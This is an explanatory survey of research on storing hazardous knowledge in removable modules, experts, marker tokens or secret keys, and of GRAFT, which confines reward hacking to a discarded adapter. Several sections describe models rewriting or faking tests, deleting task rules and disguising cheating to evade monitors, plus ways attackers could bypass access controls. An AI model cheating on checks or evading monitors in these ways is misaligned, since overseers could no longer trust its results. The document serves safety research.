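Here h_in is the list of numbers the layer receives for a token. E₁ is the core MLP, which is part of the shared weights, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is a switch set to 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1. Setting the virology switch to 0 removes that module's term from the sum in every layer. GRAM has no learned router, so the labels on the text determine the switches during training, and the operator sets them afterwards.

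Three settings control how training treats the modules:

- Auxiliary spread is the probability that a batch of text on a restricted subject updates the shared weights as well as the module.
- Core robustness is the probability that a batch of general text runs with one randomly chosen module switched on.
- The auxiliary factor is how often training uses text on a restricted subject, relative to that subject's natural share of the data.

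In the run with 800 million parameters, one batch of virology text contains 672 extracts of 1,024 tokens each, or about 690,000 tokens. The virology module is switched on, and the other three modules are switched off. One extract might include the statement that latent herpes simplex virus expresses a single viral RNA. To predict the word "RNA", the model passes the preceding words through 24 layers. In each layer, the core MLP (6,400 hidden units) and the virology module (640) receive the same input, and the layer adds their outputs.

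Suppose the model gives "RNA" too low a probability. The algorithm calculates how the shared core and the virology module should each change to raise it. Auxiliary spread is 0.5 in this run, so the algorithm randomly updates both half the time and only the virology module the other half. The modules for the other subjects took no part in the prediction and don't change in either case.

Setting a weight's gradient to zero may not keep the weight fixed, because the usual optimizer, the program that turns gradients into steps, carries momentum over from earlier batches. Roland and colleagues therefore give each module its own optimizer and the shared weights another, so that training can skip a step for one group entirely.

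Virology made up 0.25% of the training text, and an auxiliary factor tripled how often it appeared. That comes to very roughly 175 virology batches out of some 23,000. The general weights would have learned from about half of those, so Anthropic is simplifying when it describes these weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text.

One reason to let the shared weights learn from virology papers is that those papers also teach a good deal of ordinary English and general science. Roland and colleagues tested this on children's stories by raising auxiliary spread from 0 to 1. The compute ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose module was on. But it also rose from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics whose module was off, which removed much of the separation. They settled on an auxiliary spread between 0.3 and 0.5.

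Core robustness also works best in a middle range. At 0, switching a module on cut the compute ratio on general stories from 0.98 to 0.87, presumably because the module had never learned to leave performance on those stories intact. At 1, the core came to depend on having at least one module on, and the ratio fell to 0.79 with all of them off.

### How well the modules worked

The children's stories came from a collection of two million, each with one of 48 topic labels. Roland and colleagues gave each of four restricted topics its own module and trained a model with 26 million parameters. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one on only the other 44 topics and four on those 44 plus one restricted topic each. The table shows average compute ratios, and a good method has high numbers in the first two columns and a low number in the third. The third row is LoRA, which adds a separate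 adapter for each restricted topic to a model trained on none of them.

| Method | General stories | Topic kept | Topics removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering, five models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, one model | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

GRAM's results came very close to those of filtering. LoRA's figure for removed topics was lower partly because the model was weaker overall, since the adapters used part of a fixed training budget. DEMix did badly at everything because it has no large shared core.

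In one example, the model continued a story in which a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home. With the module for alien encounters on, he finds a small glowing alien. With the module off, the model can still write a story, but Samuel sees tiny robots working in the fields instead.

GRAM also worked with more topics. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of modules from four to twenty, the ratio on general stories stayed at about 0.88, and the ratios on the topics were still much lower with their modules off than with them on.

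The 800-million-parameter run used more realistic material. The model trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics documents and Lisp code. Lisp, an uncommon programming language, stood in for a company's private code. The general data included other scientific papers in the same format, so a module couldn't look useful just because it had learned how papers are formatted.

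GRAM again roughly matched filtering on general text, the subject it kept and the subjects it removed, averaged over five configurations. With the virology module on, the model reached a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology, so a trusted user would lose almost nothing compared with an ordinary model. The operator could also turn the module up gradually by multiplying its output by any number from 0 to 1. As that number rose, virology performance improved smoothly while general performance stayed flat.

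I wouldn't read too much into the subjects, because the virology was published research and the cybersecurity papers included ones on networking and operating systems. The run tested whether training can separate one technical subject from another, which access control requires, but not whether the public model was safe.

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion. At every size, GRAM performed much like a filtered model that kept virology and lacked the other three subjects. As the models grew, they fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, as measured by the compute ratio. This is encouraging, because the method has to work on large models to be useful. But in absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones,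 and a developer worried about what an attacker can do with the public model should care about the absolute level.

The evidence is also thinner for the largest models, with only one run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology with the module on, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in how they handled batches. A large batch doesn't fit in memory, so training splits it into pieces and adds up their gradients. In most of the smaller runs, every piece in a batch had the same kind of text. At 5 billion, a batch could mix several kinds, so they had to add up each module's gradients from only the pieces meant for it. In a check at 200 million parameters, this change alone raised the compute ratio on subjects with their module on from 0.75 to 1.11 and hardly affected removal. They now think they oversampled the restricted subjects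 at 5 billion, and they drew a dotted line on their chart where they believe the result should have been. The explanation is plausible, but it also means that the largest run didn't use quite the same training method as most of the others.

Training five filtered models takes five runs and GRAM takes one, so GRAM uses a fifth of the compute. Filtering would take 16 runs to match every combination of GRAM's four switches. A company that wanted only a public model and a full one would save much less compute with GRAM, since filtering would then take two runs.

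### Ordinary adapters did about as well

GRAM's closest rival is the LoRA approach from the table. The developer trains one model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a separate adapter on each restricted subject, mixed with some general text. In the 800-million-parameter run and across the range of sizes, LoRA did about as well as GRAM for the same compute. At 200 million parameters, LoRA removed the restricted subjects slightly better, with a compute ratio of 0.61 on them against 0.69 for GRAM.

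The LoRA results weaken Anthropic's objection that filtering needs a separate training run for each set of capabilities, because they suggest that a developer can train one filtered model and add virology knowledge afterwards with little extra training. This supports the general case for storage, since adapters are familiar and easy to detach, and the shared weights are never trained on text the filter removed. It is less favorable to GRAM in particular.

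The two methods did differ when Roland and colleagues switched on several subjects at once. GRAM's performance on virology stayed the same with all four modules on, even though it had never trained in that configuration. LoRA got worse in every category with all four adapters on. Roland and colleagues say they can't clearly explain why.

How much this matters depends on the customers. A vaccine laboratory probably needs only the virology adapter. A government agency that works on both biological and computer threats might need two subjects, and the developer could train one more adapter on both. Training an adapter for each combination is manageable with four subjects, but with twenty there would be too many combinations to prepare in advance.

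The experiments may also have made LoRA look better than it is, because the restricted subjects were small and an adapter can learn only a limited amount. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that a model may learn a subject less well from fine-tuning than from pretraining, so a virology adapter might do worse than GRAM if the developer had billions of tokens of virology to teach. GRAM has another advantage when many labels are missing, but as long as the labels are good, I don't see a strong reason to prefer it.

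The architecture of the added component seems to make little difference. When Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters, or replaced the LoRA adapters with small MLPs, the results hardly changed. The results depended on whether the model learned the restricted subjects throughout pretraining or in a separate stage at the end.

### A separate mask for every article

Four modules are enough for four broad subjects, but someone might want to control access to a single book or one company's documents. Ghosal and colleagues designed their natively unlearnable models, or NULLs, for this finer control. In their billion-parameter Wikipedia model, each of the six million articles has its own random set of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000, plus the neurons that all articles share.

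Giving each article its own neurons would take hundreds of millions of neurons per layer. If each article instead gets a random 100 of the pool's 8,000 neurons, two articles share an average of only 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25, which proved few enough to work.

NULLs relies on interference between articles, rather than blocking gradients to the shared neurons as GRAM does. Suppose only one article mentions the year a certain bridge opened. Whenever that article comes up in training, both the shared neurons and the article's own neurons start to learn the year. But the shared neurons are also used for millions of other articles, and training on those tends to overwrite it. The article's own neurons are used for only about one in 80 of the others, so they retain it better. Once they predict the year correctly, there is little error left for the shared neurons to learn from. A fact that appears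 in many articles gets reinforced in the shared neurons and stays there.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this with fill-in-the-blank questions and a measure called the truth ratio:

truth ratio = P(correct answer) ÷ average P(plausible wrong answers)

They adjusted each probability for the length of the answer and counted a fact as known when the ratio was above 1. They switched off an article by using the neurons of the most similar other article instead. Most of the facts that the model lost were ones that a model retrained without the article couldn't predict either. The model also scored about the same as a standard one on four general benchmarks, averaging 56.0% against 55.5%.

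For dangerous knowledge, that selectivity is a problem. If thirty papers describe the same laboratory technique, switching off the neurons for one paper won't remove it, and the technique may well be stored in the shared neurons, which can't be switched off. The developer would have to treat all of virology as a single source from the start. Ghosal and colleagues tried something like this when they treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source, with its own selection of neurons, alongside 5,000 clusters of web pages. When they prompted the model with the opening words of the first book, it wrote about Hogwarts with the books' neurons on and about a city council with them off. So the method can handle a broad source, but it then does much the same job as a GRAM module.

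NULLs seems better suited to rights over particular texts. A publisher could license its articles to only some of a company's customers if the company had defined the publisher as a source before training. Requests that don't match a source defined in advance remain an open problem.

### What nobody has tested yet

Almost all of the evidence for GRAM and SGTM is about loss, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A virologist needs help with planning an experiment or working out why one failed. Nobody has measured how well a GRAM model with its virology module on can give that help, or how much of it the public model could still give. Loss usually tracks ability reasonably well, but a small difference in loss on virology papers could correspond to a large difference in practical skill, or the reverse.

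The models were also unfinished, because Roland and colleagues tested GRAM straight after pretraining, before the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Those later stages normally update all the weights, and they might add some virology knowledge to the shared weights or stop the module from working with them. A developer would also have to decide whether to run those stages with the modules on, off or both. Testing GRAM after these stages seems like the most important next experiment, and it needn't be very expensive at the model sizes the team has already trained.

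Anthropic says it isn't sure it will ever use GRAM in a production model, and Roland and colleagues admit that the method would complicate such a system in ways developers may prefer to avoid. SGTM's penalty of about 5% on general topics would be worth about $50 million on a training run that costs a billion dollars. GRAM's cost is less clear. Its core had a compute ratio close to 1 in most tests, but a company would also have to label its whole training set by subject.

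A reader on LessWrong, where Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues also posted their results, raised a more basic doubt about whether removing a module will matter once models can work out the missing knowledge for themselves. As with filtering, an attacker could put virology papers in the prompt. One reply was that a company running the model on its own servers could notice this. Such monitoring becomes less effective as models need less material to fill the gap, and it doesn't help with weights that anyone can download.

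## Removable experts and marker tokens as other ways to keep the knowledge

GRAM and SGTM only work if the developer plans the module before pretraining begins. A company that already has a finished model, with virology spread through its weights, would have to pretrain a new one. Two proposals from 2026 avoid this. REX, from Jin and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory, moves the knowledge into new experts that the developer can remove. Token Inoculation, from Lee and colleagues at the South Korean company NAVER, leaves the knowledge in the shared weights and trains the model to use it only after a special marker token.

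### How REX moves knowledge into new experts

REX needs a mixture of experts because developers can add or remove experts in such a model. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes an earlier design that relies on the same property. Data owners train experts separately on their own closed data, and whoever runs the model can include or exclude each one. With the extra experts, the model did 41% better on average than one trained only on public data. But FlexOlmo trains a separate expert on each owner's data from the start, whereas REX has to handle experts that learned virology along with everything else.

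Jin and colleagues worked with three open-weight models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Intern-S2 have 256 experts in each of 40 layers, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B has 128 in each of 30 layers. In all three, the router picks eight experts per token and gives each a weight. The forget data were the WMDP collections of biology or cybersecurity texts, and the retain data were educational web pages.

The first step is to choose which experts to copy. For each expert, the researchers counted how often the router picked it on the two kinds of text, and subtracted:

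Δᵢ = frequency on forget data − frequency on retain data

Suppose the router picks one expert for 30% of virology tokens and 29% of ordinary ones, and a second expert for 12% and 2%. The first is evidently general-purpose, so a copy of it would contain little that is specific to virology. The second is the one to copy, because its difference is 10 percentage points rather than 1. In every layer, the researchers copied the eight experts with the largest differences, along with the router's parameters for them, to form the removable module.

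They then scaled down the eight original experts by a fixed factor, between 0.3 and 0.7 depending on the model and subject. At full strength, the originals would compete with their copies for virology tokens, and the move would take much more training. Setting the originals to zero would badly damage the model's general abilities.

A short training run follows, which freezes the attention layers and the other parts that every token passes through. Forget data can update only the copies, retain data can update only the original experts, and both can update the router. On retain data, the software also sets the copies' scores to minus infinity before the router picks its eight experts, so it can pick only original ones. Training doesn't reinforce any virology knowledge still in the original experts, so that knowledge should fade.

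In four of the six experiments, including the one on Qwen3.5 and biology, the learning rate for the copies was zero, so the forget data trained only the router. "Relocating" slightly overstates what happened in those runs, because the copies just kept the knowledge they started with. Training sent more of the hazardous text to them, and the originals lost some of their knowledge.

### The two routing losses

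Two extra losses train the router to keep the two kinds of text apart. Let z be the share of the eight chosen experts' total weight that goes to the copies, averaged over tokens and layers. The mass loss is

- on forget data: λₕ · max(0, τₕ − z)
- on retain data: λₛ · max(0, z − τₛ)

For Qwen3.5, the loss is zero once the copies get at least 75% of the weight on virology text (τₕ = 0.75) and at most 2% on ordinary text (τₛ = 0.02).

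But an expert with a tiny weight still takes one of the eight places, and the mass loss barely penalises that. For each token of ordinary text, let s be the eighth-highest score among the original experts and h the highest score among the copies. Then

rank loss = average of max(0, δ − (s − h))

with δ set to 0.1. If s is 2.00 and h is 1.95, the loss is 0.05, and training pushes the scores apart until the gap reaches 0.1. Without this loss, the copies could take places on ordinary text once the model was in use, because the minus-infinity rule applies only during this training run. The router and the experts train on the sum

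total loss = next-token loss + mass loss + λᵣ · rank loss

On biology text, the copies' share of the weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. On cybersecurity text, where there was far less forget data, the share reached only 35–47%. The copies also got up to 20% of the weight on ordinary text, ten times the intended ceiling, so the router never separated the subjects as cleanly as the losses were designed to achieve.

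### Cutting the experts out, twice

The developer now removes and stores the copies and their part of the router. Some hazardous knowledge remains in the other experts and in the frozen parts, so the developer applies a light round of RMU that changes only the experts and the always-active part of three early layers.

This cleanup leaves the router frozen, which is a sensible precaution. *GRIP* (2026) describes how unlearning can change the router to send questions away from the experts that hold the answer, so that a mixture-of-experts model appears to have lost knowledge it still contains.

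Next, the developer puts the stored experts back and post-trains the whole model as usual, in these experiments on 250 million tokens of instruction-following examples. The router should keep sending text about hazardous subjects to the removable experts, so that most of what the model learns about those subjects at this stage is stored in parameters the developer will remove. The developer then cuts the experts out again to produce the public model, and approved users get the model with the experts in place.

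### What the removable experts contributed

The table shows accuracy before post-training. In each pair, the full and public models differ only in the removable experts.

| Model and subject | WMDP, original | WMDP, full | WMDP, public | MMLU, full | MMLU, public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 80.8% | 32.4% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 61.9% | 29.6% | 82.4% | 81.0% |
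| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 71.0% | 33.6% | 72.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 46.5% | 28.2% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 52.8% | 26.3% | 84.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 38.9% | 29.4% | 72.5% | 71.9% |

The most impressive result was for Qwen3.5 and biology, where removing the experts cut the hazardous score by 48.4 points and general knowledge by 2.9. Compared with the original Qwen3.5, however, the public model lost 5.2 points of general knowledge, mostly in biology and health. Accuracy on ten such subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while accuracy on all the others fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%. More surprisingly, the cybersecurity version of Gemma 4 fell from 71.4% to 53.6% on grade-school mathematics.

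Approved users also lose some capability. The full Intern-S2 model scored 61.9% on hazardous biology, against 83.4% for the original. It had scored 79.4% just before the cleanup, so most of the drop came from that step. The cleanup changes the shared weights while the removable experts are detached, so the experts work less well with those weights when they are reattached. Post-training repaired most of the damage, and the full models ended 2.3 to 6.0 points below originals that had the same fine-tuning.

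Jin and colleagues conclude from the Qwen3.5 pair that the removable experts store the hazardous knowledge, since putting them back restores 48.4 points and changes nothing else. This is probably too strong, because removing the same experts before the cleanup lowered the score by only 18.9 points. More likely, a good part of the knowledge is still in the shared weights, where the cleanup scrambles it, and hazardous text largely bypasses the scrambled experts when the removable ones are there to process it. An approved user gets the answers under either explanation, but someone who downloads the public model may be getting more virology knowledge than they would expect from its score.

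The researchers also tested whether it matters which experts are removed. They took the Intern-S2 biology model from before the cleanup and removed eight randomly chosen original experts from every layer, keeping the copies. Over five tries, the hazardous biology score averaged 78.9%, compared with 79.4% with nothing removed. Removing the copies instead lowered it to 64.3%. General knowledge was about 82% in both cases. So the drop is not just a side effect of losing eight experts per layer. This test is fairly easy to pass, though, because a random expert probably handles little virology. A harder test would remove the experts that the original model used most for virology text.

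Each experiment separated one subject from one model. GRAM's modules for four subjects worked in any combination, but it is not yet known whether a REX model could have separate sets of experts for biology and cybersecurity.

### Training a model to answer only after a token

Token Inoculation takes two rounds of training on a finished chat model. Lee and colleagues tried it on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Phi-4 families.

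The first round links the token to a subject. The training text was 5,000 of the WMDP biology documents and 10,000 documents from Wikipedia. To decide which sentences to mark, the researchers collected 1,000 sentences containing terms from laboratory manipulation, such as "plasmid" and "gain-of-function", and 1,000 containing terms from clinical medicine, such as "patient" and "outbreak". A small model turned each sentence into a vector. The difference between the averages of the two groups, scaled to length 1, gave a direction d, and each sentence s in the biology documents got the score

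score(s) = e(s) · d

where e(s) is the sentence's vector. The token went in front of every sentence that scored at least 0.15, about 40% of them. The model learned to predict the words that followed the token but got no training signal for predicting the token itself, so it had no reason to start writing it.

This score is a loose measure of danger because it mostly reflects whether the wording sounds like a laboratory or a clinic. In a paper on Epstein-Barr virus, a sentence about which immune cells control the infection is marked, but a neighbouring sentence about patients with a certain mutation is not. Still, the marking was useful. When the researchers ran the first round on unmarked text and then ran the second round, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 36.9% on hazardous biology, compared with 17.9% for the complete method.

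The second round taught the model when to answer. It used 2,000 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, with the token directly before the correct answer. For 500 of these questions, a second copy had no token and ended in a refusal. About 7,000 ordinary questions and conversations helped preserve the model's other abilities.

In normal use, the token goes at the start of the model's reply. The company's software writes that part, and customers can type only in their own turn. The next table shows how the same Qwen model did in chat format, with refusals counted as wrong answers.

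| Situation | Hazardous biology (WMDP) | Virology (MMLU) | General biology (MMLU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 79.2% | 53.6% | 89.6% |
| Company inserts the token | 80.4% | 53.6% | 84.9% |
| No token | 10.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| User types the token | 8.2% | 37.3% | 57.9% |

Approved users lose very little, less than they would with most of the full REX models before post-training. The public loses more, because without the token the model refused a fifth of the general biology questions and a quarter of the virology ones. Typing the token made the Llama model refuse practically everything, including 99% of the questions from outside science and technology.

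Lee and colleagues also had models answer in their own words, and three other language models judged whether the answers contained details that could help someone produce or enhance a biological hazard. On the 142 most hazardous questions, at least one judge flagged 88.7% of the original model's answers, 38.7% of those from a model unlearned with RMU, and 8.5% of those from the model with Token Inoculation. The unlearned model got only about a tenth of these questions right, but a wrong answer can still include a usable laboratory procedure, which refusing avoids. For a model trained only to refuse, 2.8% of answers were flagged, but in the multiple-choice tests that kind of training roughly halved the virology score.

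The knowledge is still in the model, so protection depends on the mechanism that restricts access to it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method "carries dual-use risk if the conditioning mechanism is circumvented". They recommend that companies prevent customers from including the token in anything they send, and they regard the method as one safeguard among several. They also describe the refusals as approximate because the marking relies on approximate scores.

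### How well a learned boundary holds

REX physically separates whatever part of the knowledge its removable experts contain. With Token Inoculation the separation is learned, and the model has to infer from examples when it should answer. The best evidence comparing physical and learned separation comes from research on unwanted behaviours.

In inoculation prompting, developers fine-tune a model on data that contain a bad habit, under a prompt that asks for that habit. They hope the model will then show the habit only when asked. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, found that other prompts could also bring it out, including ones that told the model not to be malicious or evil. They compared this technique with putting the habit in a removable adapter. They first trained a LoRA on the bad habit alone, then attached it, frozen, while a second LoRA learned from the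 mixed data, and finally removed the first one. In the three experiments that looked for accidental triggers, the plain version of this method added none. Two versions with learned gates, which varied the frozen adapter's strength from token to token, did add some. However, the plain version kept less of the behaviour the researchers wanted the model to learn.

A single reserved token makes a sharper boundary than a sentence. In *Don’t Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues trained models to show a bad habit after a one-token password and to behave well after incorrect passwords. The correct password had a much stronger effect than the closest wrong one they tried. A token the model's makers had reserved but never used worked about as well as a rare word, and a company can strip such a token from whatever users type. But in some experiments, the password triggered part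 of the bad habit even when the prompt contained no other request for it.

None of these methods protects a model once an attacker has its weights, because the attacker can retrain it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover a capability hidden behind a password.

### A secret key for open weights

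El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, tried to lock knowledge inside weights that anyone can download. Their key lists attention heads and MLP neurons to swap between layers, covering about 5% of the parameters. Without the key, the model runs as released, but someone who has it can make the swaps to get a different network built from the same weights.

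Swapping parts of an ordinary finished model would wreck it, so the model has to practise with both arrangements throughout pretraining. During this stage, the swappable parameters learn only from the keyed arrangement, which teaches the public arrangement not to depend on them. Afterwards, the developer trains just those parameters on the private data, with the loss

loss = keyed model's loss on private data + β · change in the public model's outputs

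A model of 180 million parameters recalled all 400 facts in a set of invented biographies with the key and none without it. Accuracy stayed near zero until more than 90% of the key's swaps were correct. For a model of 650 million parameters, the key takes up about 13 kilobytes, compared with 11 megabytes for a LoRA adapter that would do a similar job. Pretraining needs about 5% more computation per step if the keyed arrangement gets one update in twenty, and the smaller model also needed roughly 6% more steps to match an ordinary one.

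The title overstates these results. The two models are tiny by current standards, nobody has proved that the scheme is secure, and the private training leaves statistical traces that partly reveal which parameters belong to the key. El Feghali and colleagues themselves warn that an attacker with a lot of computing power might use such traces to search for the swaps.

### Open release, cost and trust

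REX is the safest of these methods for an open release, because nobody can prompt the public model into using experts it doesn't have. The remaining risks are that the shared weights still hold some of the knowledge, and that someone steals the experts and puts them back. A developer can't safely release a Token Inoculation model. A keyed model is meant for release, but every download includes the locked knowledge. If an approved user leaks the 13-kilobyte key, or someone works out the swaps five years later, the developer can't recall the copies.

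Token Inoculation probably takes the least compute for a company that already has a model. Its first round used at most about 31 million tokens, and the training ran on eight GPUs. REX used about 270 million tokens to separate biology from Qwen3.5 and about 12 million for cybersecurity, followed by the cleanup. These amounts are trivial compared with pretraining. REX has more serious drawbacks: it needs a mixture of experts and a lot of tuning, since the scaling factor, learning rates and cleanup settings varied across the six experiments. To get a keyed model, the company would have to pretrain again.

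REX needn't be more expensive to run, because a company could serve everyone from one copy of the full model and block the removable experts for public users. In two checks, Jin and colleagues found that blocking the experts gave scores within half a point of removing them. But access to the experts would then depend on a software setting that the company has to get right for every customer, and a thief who copied the running model would get the experts too.

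If a developer releases a REX public model, outsiders can test how much virology is left in it. With Token Inoculation, they have to trust that the developer's software strips the token from what users type and inserts it only for approved customers, and that nobody has copied the weights. A vaccine laboratory using Token Inoculation would also have to send its unpublished work to the developer as prompts. With REX, the developer could instead give the laboratory the full model to run on its own computers, but the laboratory would also have to protect it.

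For a company that never releases its weights and already vets its customers, Token Inoculation looks like a cheap improvement on ordinary refusal training, mainly because approved users keep nearly all of the model's ability. But it doesn't allow the company to publish a safe version of the model later, so a company that might want to would be better off with removable experts.

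## The case for isolating bad behaviour during training and then discarding it

A removable module can help a developer get rid of bad behaviour, such as cheating on tests, even if nobody will want the module back. The behaviour can develop in the module during training and leave the rest of the network largely unaffected. The developer then deletes the module and releases what remains.

In reinforcement learning, the reward is seldom a perfect measure of what the developer wanted, and a model can learn to exploit the difference, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Developers usually respond by having a monitor read each attempt and penalising those it flags as cheating. But monitors miss some kinds of cheating. Once the penalty outweighs the reward for the kinds the monitor catches, the other kinds may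 be the easiest way to a high reward, and the developer's figures will wrongly show that cheating has stopped.

Alex Turner, who supervised Cloud and colleagues' work on gradient routing, described an alternative in a 2024 talk: "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens."

### How a penalty can teach a model to evade the monitor

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the function that ran the tests. They used a monitor to penalise this cheating. In some runs the monitor was a larger language model acting as a judge, and in others it was a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity. With either kind of monitor, the penalised model still learned to cheat in most runs.

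The cheating was also better disguised when the judge was in use. The share of cheating attempts with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with the judge. The share that printed labelled test cases, which make a fake test look thorough, rose from 5% to 21%.

Wong and colleagues then built artificial monitors that made mistakes at random. Those that were right only 70% or 90% of the time worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A passing program earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for code that compiled. With the 90% monitor, they estimate that cheating earned 0.8 points on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. But if a monitor with the same accuracy always missed one particular trick, a model that found the trick would earn 3.5 points every time. A monitor's accuracy before training therefore matters less than whether its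 mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn.

### How GRAFT uses a monitor

Ward and colleagues use the monitor to decide which parameters learn from an attempt, and leave the attempt's reward alone. They call the method GRAFT, short for gradient routing adapter fine-tuning. They freeze a pretrained model and add two small groups of neurons beside the MLP in every layer, so that the layer computes

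output = MLP(x) + g_retain(x) + g_forget(x)

where x is the MLP's input. The retain adapter should end up with the skill the developer wants, and the forget adapter with the cheating. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two together add about 0.7% to the parameter count. Both start out contributing nothing.

| Attempt | Adapters switched on | Update to retain adapter | Update to forget adapter |
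| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not flagged | Both | Normal | Normal |
| Flagged as cheating | Both | None | Doubled |
| From the anchor environment | Retain only | Normal | None |

The anchor environment is a similar task that offers no way to cheat. The released model will run without the forget adapter, and during training it runs that way only in the anchor attempts. For the 8B model, the anchor was a set of ordinary programming problems, which made up about one in seventeen attempts.

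Doubling the update for flagged attempts keeps the monitor from accidentally acting as a penalty. If a flagged attempt updated one adapter at normal strength while an unflagged attempt updated two, detected cheating would grow more slowly than undetected cheating, and the model would again drift towards cheating the monitor misses.

Ward and colleagues also changed how the algorithm scores attempts. It normally compares each attempt's reward with the average for all attempts at the same problem. They leave the flagged ones out of that average:

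advantage = (reward − average reward of unflagged attempts) ÷ standard deviation of all rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Successful cheats tend to have high rewards, so including them in the average would put most honest attempts below it. The retain adapter would then mostly learn what to avoid.

Ward and colleagues also tried LoRA adapters, but these separated the behaviours less well. Two LoRAs on the same weight matrix W add their changes together, as W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ were full matrices, each unflagged attempt would produce the same gradient for both, and they would learn the same things. Real LoRAs are more restricted, but Ward and colleagues expect a weaker form of the same effect. Separate neurons avoid this effect because they have their own inputs and outputs.

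### A banana is indeed yellow

In one of their toy tasks, a tiny model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" A correct answer earns 1 point. The reward is deliberately flawed and adds 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite", up to a total bonus of 0.3. The monitor flags all of these words except "indeed". The table includes the 10-point penalty that Ward and colleagues used for comparison on this task.

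| Answer | Reward | Flagged? | Reward after penalty | Adapters GRAFT updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | 1.0 | Both |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | −8.9 | Forget only |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | 1.1 | Both |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | Yes | −9.9 | Forget only |

Without a penalty, "actually" and "indeed" are equally good ways to cheat. Penalising "actually" leaves "indeed", which the monitor misses, as the only cheat that is still rewarded, and the model learned to use it consistently. Under GRAFT, "actually" still earns a reward of 1.1, so training doesn't favour "indeed" over it.

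GRAFT doesn't shield the retain adapter completely, though. Suppose the model gives four answers, two plain, one with "actually" and one with "indeed". The three unflagged rewards average 1.033, so before the division each plain answer has an advantage of −0.033 and the "indeed" answer has +0.067. The "indeed" answer updates both adapters, so the retain adapter also gets a small push towards "indeed".

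Ward and colleagues suggest several reasons why such pushes may not form a habit. The model may soon gain nothing from the undetected cheat, "indeed", because it reaches the 0.3 limit once it uses "actually", "exactly" and "quite". Or the forget adapter may generalise from flagged words to padding of every kind, so that the full model already predicts "indeed" and the retain adapter has little left to learn. The forget adapter may also take most of each update because it already has the relevant features, but they found only weak evidence for this last explanation.

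### Results with Qwen3-8B

The main experiment used the number puzzle in which the model writes both a short program and the test that checks it. The model could cheat by writing a test that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number be used once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor caught only the tests that always pass. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7% of attempts.

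With a penalty, the model stopped writing fake tests and instead deleted the rule on about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Ward and colleagues also found that a developer choosing among the comparison models by total reward and flagged cheating alone would release a penalised model that cheated on 28% of its attempts.

With GRAFT, the full model wrote fake tests on up to 38% of attempts. Removing the forget adapter cut all cheating to 1.6%, below the rate before training, and the model kept its 16-point gain in solve rate. The undetected kinds of cheating never became common, even in the full model, probably because fake tests already worked well.

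In comparison runs where both adapters learned from every attempt, deleting one at the end still left cheating at roughly 22%, so splitting the learning across two adapters was not enough. Training on the anchor problems alone taught no cheating but improved the puzzle score only slightly. With no protection, two of the three runs collapsed.

The result was less one-sided in a milder version of the puzzle, where only half of the prompts allowed cheating. All the methods solved about the same number of puzzles in that version, and asking the model to cheat during training suppressed cheating as effectively as GRAFT did, with much less work.

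### Smaller and larger models

The banana questions were one of six toy tasks for SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. Others included sorting numbers and naming the country a city is in. Models still cheated when flagged answers were penalised or dropped from training, almost entirely in ways that went undetected. Models trained with GRAFT cheated less than those trained with any other method, but they often learned the task less well than penalised models.

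GRAFT also failed outright in some experiments. In a harder version of the sorting task, the model copied out the unsorted list every time. It never produced a sorted list for the algorithm to reward, so neither adapter learned to sort. In an addition task, Ward and colleagues swapped the words the monitor could and couldn't detect, and the final model cheated about 60% of the time. The swap hid the word "indeed", which was by far the more common form of cheating at the start. But GRAFT often worked when the monitor missed nine in ten of the detectable cheats at random, so it seems to cope better with frequent random misses than with a monitor that can't detect the main form of cheating.

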